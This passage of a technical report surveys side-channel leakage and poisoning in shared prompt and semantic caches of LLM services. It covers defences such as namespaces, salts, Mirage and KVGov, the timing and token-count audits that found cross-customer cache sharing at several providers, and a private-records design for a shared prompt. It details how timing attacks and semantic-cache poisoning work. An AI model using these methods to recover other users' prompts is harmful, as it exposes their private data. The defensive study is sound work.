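| Mirage, default settings | measured | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered |
| Larger blocks | argued | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered |
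| Session flushing | simulated | argued | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered |
| Admission screening | simulated | argued | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered |
| SHA-256 over the complete input | uncovered | uncovered | argued | uncovered | uncovered |
| Digest checked on every hit | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | measured | uncovered |
| Keyed code for stored tensors | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | measured | uncovered |
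| Semantic search within one tenant | argued | argued | uncovered | uncovered | argued |
| LaCache | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | measured |

A defence that has been tested can still have large gaps. SafeKV, for example, protects only the text that its detector marks. Yan and Zhang tested it against the same three attacks as Mirage, and between 0% and 2% of attempts succeeded. But their attacks targeted names and medical conditions, the kind of text a detector finds most easily.

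Sun and colleagues tested namespaces in a small but realistic setup, sending requests to OpenAI through the gateway NewAPI. When two customers used the same cache key, one customer's request hit the other's cached text in all three trials. The same happened when one customer forged the other's key. After the gateway replaced the client's key with one derived by HMAC, three trials produced no such hits, and customers still hit their own entries.

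"Argued" support can be at least as strong as "measured" support. The argument for SHA-256 covers every known way of searching for a collision, whereas a measured success rate of zero covers only the attacks that someone tried. The argument for searching within one tenant is weaker because it assumes that the application always includes the tenant filter.

### KVGov's ablation

Addagada tested the parts of KVGov separately to see how much each one contributes. The simulation ran 1,000 trials with these success rates for the attacker:

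| Defence | PromptPeek | InputSnatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Salt only | 0% | 0% |
| Admission screening only | 100% | 90.5% |
| Random noise only | 0.3% | 100% |
| Session flushing only | 19.5% | 9.8% |
| All of KVGov | 0% | 0% |

The results for no defence, the salt and all of KVGov follow from how the simulation is built, so they confirm only that the program behaves as intended.

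Session flushing deletes a customer's entries when a session ends, so an attacker can succeed only while the victim is active. The 95% intervals for the attack success rate are 17.1% to 22.1% for PromptPeek and 7.9% to 11.7% for InputSnatch, but they cover only random variation between trials. A service with longer sessions could have quite different rates. Admission screening keeps prompts with personal data out of the cache, and in this test it stopped fewer than one in ten InputSnatch attacks.

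Noise appears useless against InputSnatch because the simulated attacker can see directly whether an entry is in the cache. This is realistic for a service that reports cached-token counts. Without those counts, the attacker would have to infer cache hits from timing, which noise would make harder.

The 0.3% success rate for PromptPeek (0.5% in the paper's text) greatly overstates how well noise protects the cache. The simulated attack counts as a success only if two lists of response times correlate above 0.85. Hits take 5 ms, misses take 50 ms, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 ms, which limits the expected correlation to about 0.75. The attack therefore nearly always counts as a failure, although an attacker could still tell a hit from a miss 87% of the time from a single reply. The simulated attack also chooses among known prompts by timing, whereas the original PromptPeek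 reconstructs text from the order of replies.

#### Choosing whom to audit

KVGov includes a scheduler called ORIGAMI that decides which tenants' traffic to examine for signs of probing. If v_i is the damage from a successful attack on tenant i, the scheduler audits that tenant with this probability:

p_i = max(0, 1 − λ/v_i)

It chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to the number of audits available. With three tenants with values of 10, 5 and 1, and a budget of one audit, λ is 3.33 and the probabilities are 67%, 33% and 0%. An attacker who escapes whenever there is no audit can expect to gain at most 3.33, compared with 6.67 if the operator picked a tenant at random.

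In a simulation with ten tenants and five audits, ORIGAMI reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits. It made no difference when all tenants were equally valuable. A second simulation showed 58% to 67% fewer breaches, but its attacker preferred tenants who were more likely to be audited, and a sensible attacker would avoid them. Addagada acknowledges that this simulation doesn't validate the formula. An audit also has to detect the attack, and a single request that confirms one value looks like any other.

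### The audit by Gu and colleagues

Even with the right settings, an operator should test the running service. The audit that Gu and colleagues developed needs only two accounts and accurate response times:

1. The victim account sends a random prompt of 5,000 single letters separated by spaces, which comes to 5,000 tokens.
2. The attacker account sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending. It asks for a one-token answer and times the reply.
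3. For comparison, the auditors also time a completely new random prompt, which has to miss.
4. They collect 250 timings of each kind in random order.

The random letters prevent accidental hits, since the chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below 10^-25. The auditors then compare the two sets of timings with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = the largest value of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) over all times t

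F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits that came back within time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for misses. Without caching, the two curves should be nearly the same. The team reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, the gap had to be about 27 percentage points, or slightly more after correcting for multiple tests.

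The team first looked for caching within one account, then between colleagues in one organisation, and finally between unrelated customers. Because a provider may have many servers with separate caches, they repeated the tests with the victim sending its prompt once, five times and 25 times. The largest tests used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each for chat models.

Seven providers shared caches between all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected only an embedding model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared entries only within an organisation, which matched their documentation and suggests that the audit works. The team could not extract prompts this way because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

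The audit can also miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included counts of cached tokens, but the timings of hits and misses did not differ significantly. The token counts, unlike the timings, showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

After the audit, providers' changes included ending cache sharing between organisations and updating documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. Microsoft promises not to share caches between Azure subscriptions, but its page describes caching only for GPT-4o and newer models with chat or similar functions, so the promise doesn't clearly cover the embedding model that failed the audit.

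### Newer audits

Fahey repeated the method in November and December 2025, alternating hits and misses so that changes in server load would affect both equally. The study also recorded cached-token counts. When one account repeated its own text at Groq, these counts confirmed the cache hits, but hits averaged 766 ms and misses 460 ms. A test that relies on hits being faster could easily miss such a cache.

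At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests through OpenRouter hit cached text from another OpenRouter account. This is far below the study's usual threshold of 50%, but with random prompts even one such hit is strong evidence of sharing. Timings could not have revealed this sharing, because at that hit rate the two timing curves can differ by at most 4.8 percentage points, and detecting a gap that small would take about 8,000 timings of each kind.

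The newest audit, by Sun and colleagues in August 2026, needs only four requests on services that report cached-token counts. It uses two long random prompts, P and Q, that have nothing in common.

| Request | Cached tokens if A and B share a cache | If they do not | If caching failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends P | many | 0 | 0 |
| A sends P again | many | many | 0 |
| B sends Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

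The third request shows whether the cache was working. Without it, an auditor could mistake a failed cache for good isolation. This check made a large difference in the OpenRouter results, where 12 of the 28 model labels showed sharing, one showed separation, 11 gave no clear result, and four were not tested. The study therefore does not show that the 16 labels that did not show sharing are safe.

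### Checking that a miss really missed

A timing test is easy to ruin by accident. If the "uncached" requests reuse text from earlier trials, they hit the cache too. Both sets of timings then look alike, and the tester wrongly concludes that there is no leak.

Addagada gave every uncached request a unique opening and accepted a run only if it passed five checks set in advance. Three of them are useful for almost any such test:

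1. The server's own counter must show a cache hit rate below 5% for the uncached requests. The measured rate was 0.7%.
2. The uncached time must be physically possible for the GPU.
3. Two separate rounds of measurements must agree. They differed by 1.14%.

The second check compares the measured time with the GPU's top speed. A model does about two calculations per parameter for each token, so a 7.6-billion-parameter model needs about 32 trillion calculations for a 2,119-token prompt. Doing them in 149.6 ms takes 69% of an A100's top speed. A supposedly uncached request that finished in 32.8 ms must have used the cache, because computing the whole prompt in that time would take more than three times the GPU's top speed.

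### Testing a deployment

The supplier could test its assistant as follows, using only invented customers and records:

1. Run the four-request test through every route that a real request can take, including retries, backup servers and older endpoints.
2. Repeat it with the salt missing, and then with one customer sending the other's salt.
3. Clear the GPU cache between requests, so that any remaining hit must come from a lower storage tier.
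4. Run the timing audit on a quiet server. Time the requests queued behind the probe as well as the probe itself.
5. Change one bit in a cached block on a test server and see whether the engine notices.
6. Store a harmless wrong answer in the semantic cache as one customer, and ask the matching question as another. Also count how many legitimate paraphrases still hit.

The semantic cache should be off during the first four tests. An embedding model may produce similar embeddings for different random strings of letters, so the semantic cache could return a stored answer to an unrelated prompt, which would look like a prefix cache hit.

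A few trials without cache hits are weak evidence that users are separated. Sun and colleagues found no hits in three trials with different provider credentials, but the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate extends to 71%. After 100 trials without a hit, it would extend only to 3.6%. The supplier should repeat the tests after every upgrade because routes and settings change. Sun and colleagues also suggest putting a unique marker in a protected prefix and checking regularly whether that prefix produces hits where it shouldn't.

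### A design for private records behind a shared prompt

Suppose the supplier handles 3,000 conversations in its busiest hour, with five messages each. The customer's record and first question take 460 tokens, and each later message adds about 310. The supplier runs a 7-billion-parameter model on A100 GPUs, for which the earlier measurements give about 0.055 ms of prefill time and 0.055 MB of memory per token.

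If each customer had a completely separate namespace, every conversation would begin by recomputing the system prompt. That takes 110 ms, which adds up to 330 seconds in the busiest hour, or about 9% of one GPU's time. Memory could be a bigger problem, because if copies stay in the cache for ten minutes, about 500 of them take up 55 GB.

Because the application always adds the system prompt itself, the supplier can safely share it and separate everything after it. Sun and colleagues modelled this arrangement at typical API prices, replaying 5,713 requests from WildChat conversations behind five public prompts for AI agents. Sharing only the public part cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything, because each new customer would have to pay to store the public part instead of reading it at a discount.

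| Part of the service | Choice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | shared by all customers | none compared with free sharing |
| Record and conversation | a separate namespace for each customer | about 1 ms per conversation |
| Block keys | SHA-256 | up to 0.5 ms for the first message |
| Lower storage tiers | none | up to 94 ms if the engine has evicted a conversation by the fifth message |
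| Tensors of the system prompt | error-correcting memory, and recomputation every ten minutes | 0.7 seconds of GPU time an hour |
| Answers to common questions | a semantic cache that only the supplier can fill | staff time to write the answers |
| Answers about an account | no semantic cache | a full model call every time |

To separate the records on vLLM, the supplier would have to change the engine or insert a random marker before each record. A marker of 96 to 128 bits takes up 17 to 24 tokens and could confuse the model. In one set of tests by Sun and colleagues, correct answers fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one kind of marker and to 85 with another. This problem did not appear in a smaller trial with a commercial model, so the supplier should test its own model first. If accuracy drops, the supplier can salt the whole prompt instead, which adds 110 ms per conversation but doesn't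 affect the answers.

Recomputing the system prompt also needs a small change to the engine. Recomputing it would limit the damage from a faulty block to ten minutes, or about 2,500 messages at the busiest time. Checking a digest on every hit would catch most faults sooner, but it would lose about half the time the cache saves.

The semantic cache doesn't need LaCache because customers can't add entries to it. It needs a strict similarity threshold and should answer only the first message of a conversation, since later messages depend on earlier ones.

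A service that uses a commercial API has fewer options. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request, so neither offers a way to give each of thousands of customers a separate account-level cache. Such a service would have to rely on markers or, with OpenAI, on a separate cache key for each customer.

### When defences interfere with each other

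LaCache can create its own timing signal. If the service discards the opening of a fresh answer after a failed check and starts again, a rejected match takes longer than an ordinary miss. The check took 50 to 109 ms in tests by Liang and colleagues, depending on the set-up. An attacker would learn from the delay that someone has stored a similar question with a different answer. Reusing the opening reduces the delay, and producing it in the same way for every question should remove most of what remains. Accepted matches would still be much faster than misses.

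The check also takes longer when the prompt is long. Before the model can write the opening of an answer about a customer's bill, it has to process the record and the question, which takes about 25 ms if the system prompt is cached. If the service salts the whole prompt, the first check in a conversation takes another 110 ms.

Digests reduce the timing gap but don't close it. Checking every block of Addagada's longer prefix would roughly halve the gap, so if the noise is random, an attacker would need about four times as many independent timings to detect it.

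Slow encryption could reverse the timing signal by making cache hits slower than misses. VeilKV took far longer to restore tensors than a GPU would need to recompute them. Mirage can't hide this difference, because it can only delay replies, and a slow hit would arrive after the target time for a miss.

Mirage also makes little sense for text that already has a separate namespace. It would delay replies when customers reuse their own cache entries, even though no other customer could hit those entries. An operator should use either Mirage or a separate namespace for any given text, not both.

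Strict error handling can make a service less reliable. Sun and colleagues simulated 50,000 gateway requests with many kinds of failure, and the gateway refused about a sixth of them because it could not guarantee separation between users. A real service should see far fewer failures, but its operators still have to decide whether to refuse such requests or process them without a cache, which is safe and usually better for the customer.

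### Tests of complete combinations

Nobody appears to have tested attacks on a service that combines separate namespaces, sound keys, tensor checks and a protected semantic cache. KVGov combines several controls, but Addagada tested the combination only in simulation, and only for prefix caches. Yan and Zhang compared four defences one at a time on a real engine, and tested Mirage separately on semantic caches. Pennas and colleagues also compared alternatives without combining them.

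VeilKV comes closest to combining the layers for stored tensors, with encryption, authentication and ownership checks on vLLM, but it covers only the prefix cache. Liang and colleagues say that designing a defence that protects a semantic cache against both poisoning and timing attacks is an open problem.

The overheads in the supplier's table come from separate tests and estimates. Hashing, prefill and answer checks would compete for the same processors and memory on a busy server, so together they could slow replies by more than the individual figures suggest.
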